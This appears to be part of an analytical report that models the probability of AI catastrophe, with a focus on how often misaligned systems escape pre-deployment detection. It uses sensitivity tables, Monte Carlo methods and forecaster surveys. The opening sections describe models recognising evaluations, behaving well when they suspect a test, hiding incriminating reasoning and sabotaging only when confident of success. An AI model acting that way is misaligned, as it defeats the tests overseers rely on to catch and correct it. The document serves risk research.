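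In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the ability directly. They showed 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers using AUROC, a statistic that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given a random transcript of each kind, the model rates the test transcript as more test-like about 89% of the time, counting ties as half. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model always had the highest score.

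An AUROC of 0.89 measures how well a model distinguishes tests from other interactions, not the share of tests it recognises or the share of misaligned systems that tests miss. Li and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests when asked, not whether they think about tests unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. They treat their scores as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, which assumes that the models answer honestly. Nobody has tested that assumption. Even imperfect recognition could cause trouble, because a misaligned system that behaved well whenever it was in doubt could pass tests that it only suspected were tests.

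More realistic tests can solve part of the problem. AISI built a simulated workplace and used it to rerun tasks from its staff's real use of Claude. Models couldn't reliably tell these runs from the originals. But when asked, they could still distinguish alignment tests from harmless everyday work, apparently because the tasks themselves revealed which were tests. AISI adds that its tests might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

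System cards, in which developers describe a model's testing and safety, show the problem continuing through 2026. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always express in its written reasoning. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the company's new model, Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, partly because the model may recognise when it is being tested. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information,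 which makes problems harder to catch by reading it.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, went further. Transformer, a publication, reported Apollo's view that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment, given its greater awareness of tests. In terms of Bayes' rule, an aligned and a misaligned Astra might pass these tests at similar rates.

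There is less evidence on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of evaluation awareness and repeated its automated audits. According to the system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, some forms of misbehaviour rose modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, while other results changed little. Anthropic also suggested a more innocent explanation for the rise, which is that the model may spot attempted misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. We also can't infer from a modest effect in one model how a badly misaligned one would behave.

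More tests of the same kind may not help much. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits what all the tests together can reveal.

### Turning the evidence into low, central and high values

These studies, Carlsmith's report and *The Economics of p(doom)* contain no expert estimate of u. Kaur lists structured expert elicitation, a formal way of collecting specialists' estimates, among the kinds of evidence whose weight still needs proper statistical treatment. An analyst therefore has to combine test results with explicit judgements about what the tests leave out.

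One way to do this is to build u from three inputs:

u = t × [a + (1 − a)s] + (1 − t)

Here t is the share of misaligned systems that developers test before deploying them, and a is the share of those tested systems that recognise the tests and therefore behave well enough to pass. s is the share of the remaining tested systems for which no credible finding reaches the people who can stop the deployment. As in the running example, the calculation assumes that developers deploy every misaligned system they fail to detect.

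The analyst first estimates s from the study whose auditors, tools and access most resemble those of a real release audit. The analyst should count different systems, not transcripts or runs, and calculate bounds as well as the average. The analyst then adjusts s for the differences between planted and real flaws, and writes down the reason for each adjustment. If the systems with planted flaws could already pass by recognising tests, the measured miss rate includes some of a, and the analyst should reduce a to avoid counting the same misses twice.

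Nobody has measured a, so the analyst has to choose its value by judgement. An AUROC score is not a substitute. The value of t depends on how many developers test their systems and whether they finish testing before internal use begins. Incidents discovered only in real use are also evidence of misses, but they can't be turned into a miss rate because nobody knows the total number of misaligned systems.

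The table shows three sets of inputs. They are illustrative judgements, although two of the values for s are close to AuditBench results.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| t, share of misaligned systems tested in time | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| a, share of those that pass because they recognise the tests | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| s, share of the rest that decision-makers never learn about | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
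| Resulting u | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

The low case, 0.1, requires nearly every developer to test in time, very few systems to pass by recognising a test, and audits to miss only one in twenty of the rest. Nobody has demonstrated a miss rate this low for well-hidden flaws. But a human auditor caught all three overt saboteurs, and Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems when there is no successful deception, so the value is optimistic but not absurd. A much lower value would require excellent tests and almost complete testing across the industry.

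The central value of s, 0.5, is close to the 42% miss rate of AuditBench's best tool. That miss rate comes from a small agent trying to name behaviours that were mostly far from catastrophic, so the match isn't evidence that 0.5 is right for future systems. The main reason to use 0.5 is that it is a round number in the middle of a range that the evidence can't narrow.

The high case uses the average miss rate on AuditBench's hardest models and assumes that half of all tested misaligned systems pass because they recognise the tests. This case could occur if future systems' misalignment were well hidden, the systems were good at spotting tests, and some developers didn't test at all. At a value of 0.9, somebody still detects one misaligned system in ten, perhaps because its flaw shows up even when it is trying to behave well. An analyst who expects systems to be highly capable of deception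 could reasonably choose a higher value.

The range from 0.1 to 0.9 is wide enough to show whether uncertainty about detection could change a decision. It is not a 95% confidence interval, and the three values don't have equal probabilities. All three auditing studies involved researchers at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so an estimate of u for the whole industry should allow for the possibility that other developers' audits may not perform as well.

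Better auditing results would narrow the range only partly. Suppose a developer caught 59 of 59 varied and well-hidden flaws in models that did not recognise the tests, and an analyst lowered s in the high case from 0.78 to 0.05. With t and a unchanged, u would fall from 0.90 to 0.57. It would remain above one half because some systems would still recognise their tests and others would not be tested at all.

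## Changing the factor while holding everything else fixed

The range chosen for u, from 0.1 to 0.9, is ninefold. Whether the total also changes ninefold depends on what else is in the formula. In the simplest case, developers never deploy a system they know to be misaligned (k = 0) and no other route leads to catastrophe (r = 0). The formula is then a pure product:

P = m × u × h

With m = 0.4 and h = 0.25, the total is 1% when u is 0.1 and 9% when u is 0.9. The second total would be nine times the first for any other values of m and h too. Carlsmith also multiplies the probabilities of his six premises, so doubling any one of them doubles his total.

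Putting k and r back breaks this proportion. Multiplying out the full formula separates the part that contains u from the part that doesn't:

P = (m × h × k + r) + m × h × (1 − k) × u

If the other inputs stay fixed, the total rises linearly with u. The slope is m × h × (1 − k), which is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.08 in the running example, so each increase of 0.1 in u adds 0.8 percentage points to the total. Moving u from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the total from 4.8% to 11.2%, a factor of 2.3.

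| Version of the formula | Total at u = 0.1 | Total at u = 0.9 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure product (k = 0, r = 0) | 1.0% | 9.0% | 9.0 |
| With other routes only (k = 0, r = 0.02) | 3.0% | 11.0% | 3.7 |
| With overrides only (k = 0.2, r = 0) | 2.8% | 9.2% | 3.3 |
| Full formula (k = 0.2, r = 0.02) | 4.8% | 11.2% | 2.3 |

Other routes add two percentage points at every value of u, which shrinks the ratio but not the difference. Overrides shrink both, because there is still a one-in-five chance that the developer deploys a misaligned system after a test catches it. Each additional catch therefore prevents only 80% of the risk it would prevent if developers never overrode a finding. If they overrode every finding (k = 1), the slope would be zero and better tests would not change the total.

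### The floor and the ceiling

The total stays within a fairly narrow range even at the extreme values of u, from 4% with perfect detection (u = 0) to 12% with no detection (u = 1).

Of the 4% floor, two percentage points come from other routes and two come from known problems that developers override (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.02). At the base value of u, overrides contribute only one point, because developers detect only half of the misaligned systems. Perfect detection doubles the number of findings and, with k fixed, the number that developers override. Getting below 4% would require reducing m, h, k or r. For example, halving the override rate k to 0.1 would lower the floor to 3%.

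At the ceiling, developers detect nothing, so they have nothing to override and k drops out. The total is m × h + r = 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12.

The floor would also be lower if developers restricted the flawed systems they knowingly deployed. With h at 0.10 for those systems and 0.25 for undetected ones, the floor would fall to 2.8%. Varying u across its range would then move the total from 3.7% to 11.1%, a factor of 3.0 instead of 2.3.

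### Elasticity

The slope depends on the units of the input, which makes it awkward for comparing inputs. Economists often use elasticity instead, which is the percentage change in the output for each 1% change in the input. For u it is

elasticity = slope × u / P = 0.08 × 0.5 / 0.08 = 0.5

A 10% rise in u, from 0.50 to 0.55, raises the total by 5%, from 8.0% to 8.4%, which is an elasticity of 0.5. If the total were a pure product of its inputs, the elasticity for each input would be 1.

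Because the line is straight, the elasticity of u is also the share of the total that perfect detection would remove. At the base values, that is four of the eight percentage points. Undetected misalignment accounts for five of the eight, but developers would still deploy one in five of those systems after detecting them, so one of the five points would remain as risk from overrides.

Elasticity rises along the line, from 0.17 at u = 0.1 to 0.64 at u = 0.9. Halving u from 0.9 to 0.45 removes 3.6 percentage points of risk, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 removes only 0.4. An elasticity calculated at one value of u is therefore a poor guide to how risk changes over a ninefold range, and it's better to calculate the total risk at both ends.

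### Percentage points or ratios

The total rises by 6.4 percentage points, which more than doubles it. Changing another input can alter that ratio while leaving the difference in points the same. If r were 0.20 instead of 0.02, because the analyst thought other routes were far more dangerous, the range for u would move the total from 22.8% to 29.2%. That is still 6.4 points, but the ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.3. Detection would look much less important to someone who looked only at ratios, although better tests would reduce the probability of catastrophe by as much as before.

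For most spending decisions, the relevant measure is the difference in percentage points, because it reflects how much harm the money would prevent. Halving a risk of 8% prevents 100 times as much expected harm as halving a risk of 0.08%. If both cost the same, the first is a much better use of money.

The difference in points also matters when a decision has a fixed limit. If a government forbade deployment whenever the total exceeded 10%, the threshold would be u = 0.75, where 0.04 + 0.08u equals 0.10. Evidence that moved u from 0.5 to 0.7 would not change the decision, but evidence that moved it to 0.8 would. Oppla's *Sensitivity analysis*, a short guide to the method, calls the search for such values threshold analysis. The threshold also depends on the other inputs. If r were 0.05, any u above 0.375 would take the total over the limit.

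Ratios are more useful when the target is a proportion, such as halving the risk. In the running example, only perfect detection would halve the risk, from 8% to 4%. Ratios also help when two forecasters disagree about the overall risk but want to know whether they agree on how much tests matter.

### Comparing the inputs one at a time

A one-way sensitivity analysis, as Oppla uses the term, changes one input while keeping the others fixed. The table does this for each of the five inputs in the running example. The range for u comes from auditing results and judgement, and the other ranges are invented.

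| Input | Elasticity at base values | Range | Total at each end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h, harm probability | 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.6 | 3.2% to 16.4% | 13.2 points |
| m, misalignment probability | 0.75 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 3.5% to 12.5% | 9.0 points |
| u, undetected-deployment factor | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 4.8% to 11.2% | 6.4 points |
| r, other routes | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 7.0% to 11.0% | 4.0 points |
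| k, override rate | 0.125 | 0 to 0.5 | 7.0% to 9.5% | 2.5 points |

With these numbers, uncertainty about detection matters less than uncertainty about harm or misalignment. This order depends on the inputs' ranges as much as on the formula. The probabilities of misalignment (m) and harm (h) enter the formula in the same way, so they have the same elasticity. Harm ranks first only because its range is wider relative to its base value.

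Different ranges could change the order, even with the same formula and base values. If analysts had good reasons to put h between 0.2 and 0.3 and m between 0.3 and 0.5, their differences would fall to 2.4 and 3.0 points, and u would come first. If auditing studies instead narrowed u to between 0.4 and 0.6, its difference would fall to 1.6 points and it would come last, below the override rate.

A fair comparison needs ranges set by the same standard. For example, an analyst might set each range so that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below it and a 5% chance of falling above it. The ranges in the table don't meet that standard, so the ranking illustrates the method and isn't a finding about AI.

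One-way analysis also hides how the inputs multiply each other. With h at 0.6, raising u from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the total from 8.7% to 24.1%. With h at 0.05, the same change raises it only from 2.6% to 3.8%. An analyst who thinks deployed misaligned systems are very likely to cause a catastrophe should therefore care much more about detection than one who thinks they would do little harm.

Changing several inputs together, which Oppla calls multi-way analysis, gives a much wider range. The total is about 1% with all five inputs at their low ends and about 45% with all five at their high ends. That spread is 44 percentage points, while the five separate differences in the table add up to only 35. The remaining points come from the inputs moving together, and there is no unique way to divide them among the inputs. The likelihood of such extreme combinations also matters, and estimating it requires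 full probability distributions.

### What a range of 1% to 40% can and can't show

Carlsmith's range of about 1% to about 40% comes from a multi-way test of this kind. (Its resemblance to the running example's 1% to 45% is a coincidence.) He also sampled the premises from probability distributions, which narrowed the range, but he cautioned that this missed some of the correlations between the premises.

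The fortyfold range can't be attributed to any one premise, including the one that partly covers detection. The footnote on the test doesn't list the low and high values, and modest changes to all six premises would be enough to produce the range. If every premise changed by the same factor, each would need to be only about 1.85 times as high in the high case as in the low case, because 1.85 to the sixth power is about 40. For premise 3, that could mean a range from 30% to 55%.

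No single premise could raise the total to 40% with the others held fixed. Premises 3 and 5, both at 40%, have the most room to rise, and raising either one to 100% would multiply the total by 2.5, to about 13%.

Detection accounts for only part of the range. Carlsmith's estimate can be made to include u by splitting premises 3 and 4 into separate stages, as in the earlier table with invented middle values, and the total is still 5.1%. Raising u from 0.1 to 0.9 then raises the total from 2.4% to 7.9%, a 3.3-fold increase. This is larger than the increase in the running example because the six premises leave out other routes to catastrophe.

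Carlsmith also reports that his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations are most salient to him. So uncertainty about detection changes his total less than this variation does.

### How far forecasters disagree about each step

One person's range may be too narrow because it reflects only what that person finds plausible. Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities. Nine of the twelve reviewers with public comments gave a figure for every premise. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The table gives the superforecasters' median forecasts after a final round of updates in May 2023.

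| Premise | Carlsmith | Lowest and highest of nine reviewers | Reviewers' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 25% to 90% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 65% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 90% | 63% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 50% | 5% |
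| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 90% | 40% |

The nine reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to 65%. Not all of the reviewers reached their estimate by multiplying their probabilities for the six premises. The reviewer who estimated 65% gave probabilities that multiply to about 44%. His overall estimate may be higher because the premises leave out some of the scenarios that worried him. The superforecasters' median overall estimate was 1%, but multiplying their median probabilities for the premises gives only 0.2%.

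The superforecasters gave premise 3, the one closest to detection, a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Replacing his figure with their 58% raises his estimate from 5.1% to 7.4%. Their own total was lower, at 1%, because they doubted the later premises, above all premise 5. Replacing only his figure for premise 5 with their 5% lowers his estimate to 0.6%. Their lower total therefore doesn't mean that they expected alignment to be easier.

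Superforecasters' doubts about premise 5 reduce how much detection matters in absolute terms. In the version of the estimate that contains u, if premise 5 is given a probability of 5% instead of 40%, varying u across its range moves the total from 0.3% to 1.0%. The ratio is still 3.3, but the difference shrinks from 5.5 percentage points to 0.7. A superforecaster and Carlsmith could therefore agree about how well tests work and still put very different values on improving them.

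These ranges also show how much a sensitivity ranking can depend on who is asked. Measured by ratio, the reviewers disagree most about premise 3, where the highest figure is 800 times the lowest. But one reviewer gave both the 0.1% for premise 3 and the 0.5% for premise 5. Without him, the ratios for these premises fall to about five, and premise 4 has the widest disagreement, with a ratio of nine. Neither group is a random sample of informed people, and superforecasters have less of a track record on questions that take decades to settle.

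That reviewer was Thorstad, whose 2026 paper still disputes the premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking. He accepts that some misalignment may escape detection, since advanced systems are hard to interpret and a system planning to disempower humanity would have reason to hide its plan. But he doubts that the misalignment would be severe enough to cause catastrophe. Many standard examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. He argues that language models understand instructions and morality far better. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

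The refusal is weak evidence about a system that hides its aims, because such a system would probably give the same answer. But Thorstad's argument doesn't depend on tests being good. An analyst who found the argument convincing might lower m, on the strict definition of misalignment, to 0.001 and leave the rest of the running example unchanged. Increasing u from 0.1 to 0.9 would then raise the total from 2.01% to 2.02%.

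## Using probability distributions and other model structures

The running example's totals range from about 1% to about 45%. To estimate how likely different totals within that range are, an analyst needs a probability distribution for each input, which describes how likely each part of that input's range is.

### Monte Carlo sampling step by step

Monte Carlo sampling draws input values at random from their distributions, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes it among the techniques it reviews for quantifying AI risk. Applying it to the formula P = m × [u + (1 − u)k] × h + r takes four steps.

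1. Choose a distribution for each input. The simplest is the uniform distribution, in which every value in the range is equally likely. Here the ranges are 0.1 to 0.7 for m, 0.1 to 0.9 for u, 0 to 0.4 for k, 0.05 to 0.45 for h and 0.01 to 0.03 for r. Each has the running example's value at its midpoint, which makes the ranges for k, h and r narrower than in the one-way comparison.
2. Draw one value for each input. A spreadsheet can produce a random number between 0 and 1. If it produces 0.9 for u, the draw is nine tenths of the way along the range, at 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.82.
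3. Put the five values into the formula and record the total.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times.

The table shows three possible draws.

| Draw | m | u | k | h | r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.020 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.025 | 16.2% |

These distributions are simple enough that algebra gives the values a very long run would approach. The totals have a mean of 8% and a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the mean) of 4.7 percentage points. The mean equals the running example's 8% because each input's average is its old value and the draws are independent. The mean of 5,000 draws would usually fall within about 0.13 points of the true mean. More draws would reduce this sampling error, but not any error from poorly guessed distributions.

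The uniform distribution is a crude guess. It treats a u of 0.89 as being as plausible as 0.5, and a u of 0.91 as impossible, but it makes the calculation easy to check.

### The share of the variance that comes from u

The recorded totals also show how much of the uncertainty about P comes from uncertainty about u. The usual measure uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

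share from u = Var(E[P given u]) / Var(P)

E[P given u] is the average total P when u is fixed at one value and the other inputs still vary. If that average hardly changes as u changes, u contributes little to the spread in P.

To estimate the share from 10,000 draws, an analyst can sort the draws by u, divide them into 20 groups of 500, and average the totals in each group. The share is approximately the variance of the 20 averages divided by the variance of all 10,000 totals. In this example, the averages follow the line 0.04 + 0.08u. Their variance is 0.00034 and the variance of all the totals is 0.00217, so the share is about 16%.

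| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| h, harm probability | 35.4% |
| m, misalignment probability | 31.1% |
| u, undetected-deployment factor | 15.7% |
| k, override rate | 1.5% |
| r, other routes | 1.5% |
| Interactions between inputs | 14.7% |

The interactions arise because the inputs multiply each other, so some of the variation doesn't belong to any one input.

Learning the exact value of u would reduce the variance of the total by 16% on average. The standard deviation would fall only from 4.7 points to about 4.3, so most of the uncertainty about the total would remain.

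Undetected misalignment accounts for five of the eight percentage points of risk, or 62.5%. The 16% is the share of the variance that comes from uncertainty about u. If everyone knew that u was exactly 0.5, that share would be zero, but undetected misalignment would still account for five points. The variance share also depends heavily on the range chosen for u. With u between 0.4 and 0.6, it drops to about 1%.

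### One survey, 18.7% or 1.6%

The choice of how to summarise the simulated totals can matter more than any single input. In 2022 a health economist entered a prize contest with a Monte Carlo version of Carlsmith's model. The economist surveyed 42 readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents gave probabilities for steps close to Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody invents human-level AI and with no 2070 deadline. They also gave the probability that nobody would deliberately set the AI to destroy humanity, because the contest asked only about out-of-control AI.

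The economist first combined the answers to each step into a single figure and multiplied these figures, which gave 18.7%. The economist then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied those answers. This gave the headline result of 1.6%. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations.

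That figure is a geometric mean of odds. Probabilities of 50% and 1% are odds of 1 and 1/99. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product, about 0.10, which is a probability of 9%. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of 50% and 1% is 25.5%.

In the comments on the essay, the economist also reported results from other ways of combining the same answers.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
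| Arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| 5,000 simulations, arithmetic mean of the totals | 9.65% |
| 5,000 simulations, geometric mean of odds of the totals | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied, arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% has two parts. The drop to 9.7% comes from averaging the answers for each step with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean of odds, before any simulation. The geometric mean of odds gives great weight to answers close to certainty. For answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, for example, it is 99%, while the arithmetic mean is 83%. The simulation reproduces the 9.7% almost exactly when its totals are averaged with the arithmetic mean. The rest of the fall comes from averaging those totals with the geometric mean of odds, which very low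 totals reduce sharply.

About half of the simulated totals were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Many were very low because the answers are multiplied together, so a single low answer makes the total low even if the others are high. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise the result. The economist concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that much more money should go to finding out which kind of world we live in.

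The 1.6% figure is also sensitive to extreme answers. When a commenter asked about these, the economist dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each step, and the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%.

Mixing answers from different people can also lower the estimate. Suppose one forecaster gives 20% for each of six steps and another gives 90% for each. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives nearly zero and 53%, with a mean of 27%. If a simulation picks at random between them at every step, the mean is only 2.8%, because most of the simulated forecasters are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others. The two original forecasters probably disagree about something that affects all the steps. In the survey, multiplying each respondent's own answers gave a mean of 17.3%, compared with 9.65% when answers were mixed across respondents. Touzet and colleagues argue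 more broadly that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook the dependencies between event probabilities.

The economist also compared simulations with a risk below 3% to those with a risk above 35% to see which answers separated them. Among the steps that lead to an out-of-control AI, containment separated them best, meaning whether humans could stop a misaligned AI from turning its first gains into control over everyone. Respondents who called themselves experts thought humans would fail about three times in four, while the others gave roughly even odds. Alignment difficulty also separated the low-risk simulations from the high-risk ones, almost none of which had a low probability that alignment is hard.

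Containment is part of h in the formula, so the survey is some evidence that people's doubts about harm after deployment affect their totals more than their doubts about earlier steps. The survey doesn't rank u, because its questions followed Carlsmith's structure and none asked about detection alone.

### Why the mean matters more than the median

The builders of a software version of Carlsmith's model replied to this argument. They replaced each of his six probabilities with a distribution and gradually widened the distributions. The median of the simulated totals fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean fell only slightly, and only because they had held the median of each input fixed. It stayed level when they held the means fixed instead.

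Suppose a catastrophe needs two failures, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, independently of the other. The four equally likely products are 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.64. Their median is 0.16, but their mean is 0.25, the same as the product of the two average probabilities, 0.5 × 0.5. Three of the products are below 0.25, but the fourth is high enough to balance them in the mean.

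Uncertainty can raise or lower the median risk, depending on how the problem is worded. If survival needs two successes with the same uncertain probabilities, the risk of catastrophe is 1 minus the product of those probabilities. Its median is 0.84 and its mean is 0.75, so uncertainty now appears to raise the risk. The software's builders regard both effects as illusions for anyone who wants the probability of a catastrophe, because that probability is the mean.

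They also explain that the same method worked for alien civilisations because the question there was how likely it is that the number of civilisations we could detect is less than one. The answer depends on the low end of the distribution, and uncertainty does put more probability there.

For most decisions, the mean is the right number. An insurer might cover many separate projects, 60% of which have a 4.8% chance of disaster and 40% an 11.2% chance, without being able to tell them apart. The median project has a 4.8% risk, but on average 7.4% of the projects will end in disaster, so an insurer who set premiums for a 4.8% risk would lose money.

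The two risks in that example are the running example's totals at u = 0.1 and u = 0.9. An analyst who gives the low value a 60% probability and the high value 40% has a mean u of 0.42, and putting 0.42 into the formula gives the same 7.4%. When the other inputs are fixed or vary independently of u, the total is linear in u, so only the mean of u affects the mean total. Someone certain that u is 0.5 and someone who thinks 0.1 and 0.9 are equally likely should both report 8%.

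Ignorance about detection should raise or lower the reported risk only if it changes the mean. For example, an analyst who thinks that auditing studies have mostly tested easy flaws might extend the range for u upwards but not downwards, which would raise the mean, and the total should then rise.

The spread still matters for deciding what to investigate. Suppose again that a government forbids deployment above a total of 10%. The person who is certain that u is 0.5 would learn nothing from a study of detection. The person torn between 0.1 and 0.9 reports the same 8%, but a study might show that u is 0.9 and the total is 11.2%, in which case the government would forbid the deployment.

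### Do long chains of premises lower the estimate?

All of these calculations assume the model's structure is sound. Critics of Carlsmith's method object to that structure, and call the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give very high probabilities to anything, so each extra premise lowers the product more than it should. If six premises each deserve 95%, the product is 74%, but a forecaster who won't go above 80% for any of them will get at most 26%.

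Carlsmith lists two further problems. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they underestimate how connected the premises are. The conclusion can also be true even when a premise is false, so he calls his figure a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI.

He replies that a short argument has the opposite weakness, because someone who estimates the conclusion directly, or in two steps, may forget how many separate things have to happen. A bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and some events do need many conditions. His three-premise version also comes to about 5%, but he tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions, so the agreement is not an independent check. He also thinks the argument may overstate the risk, because the whole story strikes him as "a very specific way things could go" and because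 most of the people he discusses it with are unusually worried about AI.

The evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. The superforecasters' median probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 0.2%, while their median overall estimate was 1%. The critics predict a gap in this direction, but a product of medians need not match any one person's view. In the survey of 42 people, however, respondents' overall estimates were close to what they got by multiplying the steps. One forecaster who commented on Carlsmith's draft thought the downward pull was often useful, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

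The same hesitation can push u in the other direction when an analyst estimates it by listing the ways a misaligned system might get through. Suppose the analyst lists five independent routes and won't give any of them less than 5%. The probability that at least one succeeds is then at least about 23%, even if the true figure is close to zero. An analyst who splits m, u and h into finer pieces should therefore check the results against direct estimates of all three.

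### When survival needs many successes

Carlsmith's premises describe a catastrophe that requires several failures in a row. Other writers start from what is needed to avoid catastrophe. Nate Soares, for example, argues that many groups are working on advanced AI, that any one of them could cause a disaster, and that a long list of things must go right to prevent it. With six independent conditions at 50% each, the risk of catastrophe is 1.6% if all six must hold for it to happen, and 98.4% if all six must hold to prevent it.

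The two structures are logically compatible. A forecaster who negates each of the six premises and assigns consistent probabilities will get the same total. The difference comes from which conditions a writer lists. A list of necessary failures leaves out routes to disaster that skip one of them, and if the writer lists necessary successes instead, unplanned ways to survive are left out. The software's developers note that many experts find such survival plausible.

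Some published models combine alternatives, any one of which is enough, with requirements that must all be met. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, any one of three outcomes avoids doom: transformative AI never arrives, it arrives but doesn't take over, or it takes over and is both aligned and corrigible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines survival after a civilisation-scale catastrophe as avoiding all three existential endpoints it assesses.

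How much detection affects the total depends on the model's structure. Suppose survival requires developers to catch the misaligned systems and five other things to go right. Suppose also that the chance of catching them rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which is like lowering u from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Chance of each of the five other successes | Risk of catastrophe before | Risk after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
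| 90% | 70.5% | 46.9% | 23.6 points |
| 50% | 98.4% | 97.2% | 1.2 points |

In the running example, the same improvement lowers the total by 3.2 points. Detection can therefore matter much more in a model where survival requires many successes, but only if the other successes are likely. Otherwise, better tests barely lower the estimated probability of catastrophe.

An analyst who can't choose between structures can give each a weight and average their totals. The software version similarly lets users weigh Carlsmith's model against broader considerations, such as the past record of predictions about technology. With 80% weight on the running example and 20% on the structure where the other successes are each 90% likely, the combined total is 20.5% at u = 0.5. That is 12.5 points above the running example alone, a bigger change than the 6.4 points from moving u across its whole range.

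### Several systems instead of one

The running example has a single candidate system. Suppose instead that developers build five in the same period, each with m = 0.4 and k = 0.2, and that what happens to one has no bearing on the others. For one system, the probability of being misaligned and deployed is

0.4 × [0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2)] = 0.24

The probability that none of the five systems is both misaligned and deployed is 0.76 to the fifth power, or 25%, so the chance that at least one misaligned system reaches deployment is 75%. With u = 0.1, the probability for one system is 0.112, and the chance for at least one of the five is 45%.

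| Systems | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 24% | 2.1 | 13 points |
| 5 | 45% | 75% | 1.7 | 30 points |
| 20 | 91% | 99.6% | 1.1 | 9 points |

As the number of systems grows, the ratio shrinks because a probability can't go above 100%, while the difference first grows and then shrinks. With five systems, better tests prevent any misaligned deployment in 30 cases out of 100. With 20 systems, at least one misaligned system gets through in most cases, even at u = 0.1.

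If each misaligned system that is deployed has an independent 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, the five systems together carry a risk of 27% at u = 0.5 and 13% at u = 0.1, before adding other routes to catastrophe. The ratio is 2.0, close to its value for a single system, because these probabilities are further from 100%. How much u matters for the same five systems therefore depends on whether an analyst is concerned with the first misaligned deployment or with catastrophe.

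These figures assume that the tests fail independently. In practice, developers may share a method, such as an automated auditor, and a kind of flaw that it can't recognise would get past every developer that uses it. In the extreme case, the shared test has a 50% chance of missing every misaligned system and a 50% chance of catching every one, so u for each system is still 0.5.

If the shared test fails, any misaligned system is deployed, and the chance that at least one of the five is misaligned is 92%. If the test works, a misaligned system is deployed only through an override, and the chance of at least one is 34%. The average of the two is 63%, compared with 75% for independent tests. At u = 0.1 the same calculation gives 40%, so the ratio of 63% to 40% is 1.6.

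Sharing a fallible test leaves the expected number of misaligned deployments at 1.2 out of five but bunches them together. This makes it less likely that any occur, but raises the chance of three or more from 9% to 16%. The shared test is therefore safer if one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe. It is more dangerous if a catastrophe takes several systems acting at once, or if society could cope with one failure but not three.

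The same thing happens when the analyst doesn't know u. Suppose u is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability, and is the same for all five systems. The chance of at least one misaligned deployment is 45% if u is 0.1 and 90% if it is 0.9, with a mean of 67%. Putting the average u of 0.5 into the formula would give 75%. With several systems, this chance is no longer linear in u, so uncertainty about u changes the mean as well as the median.

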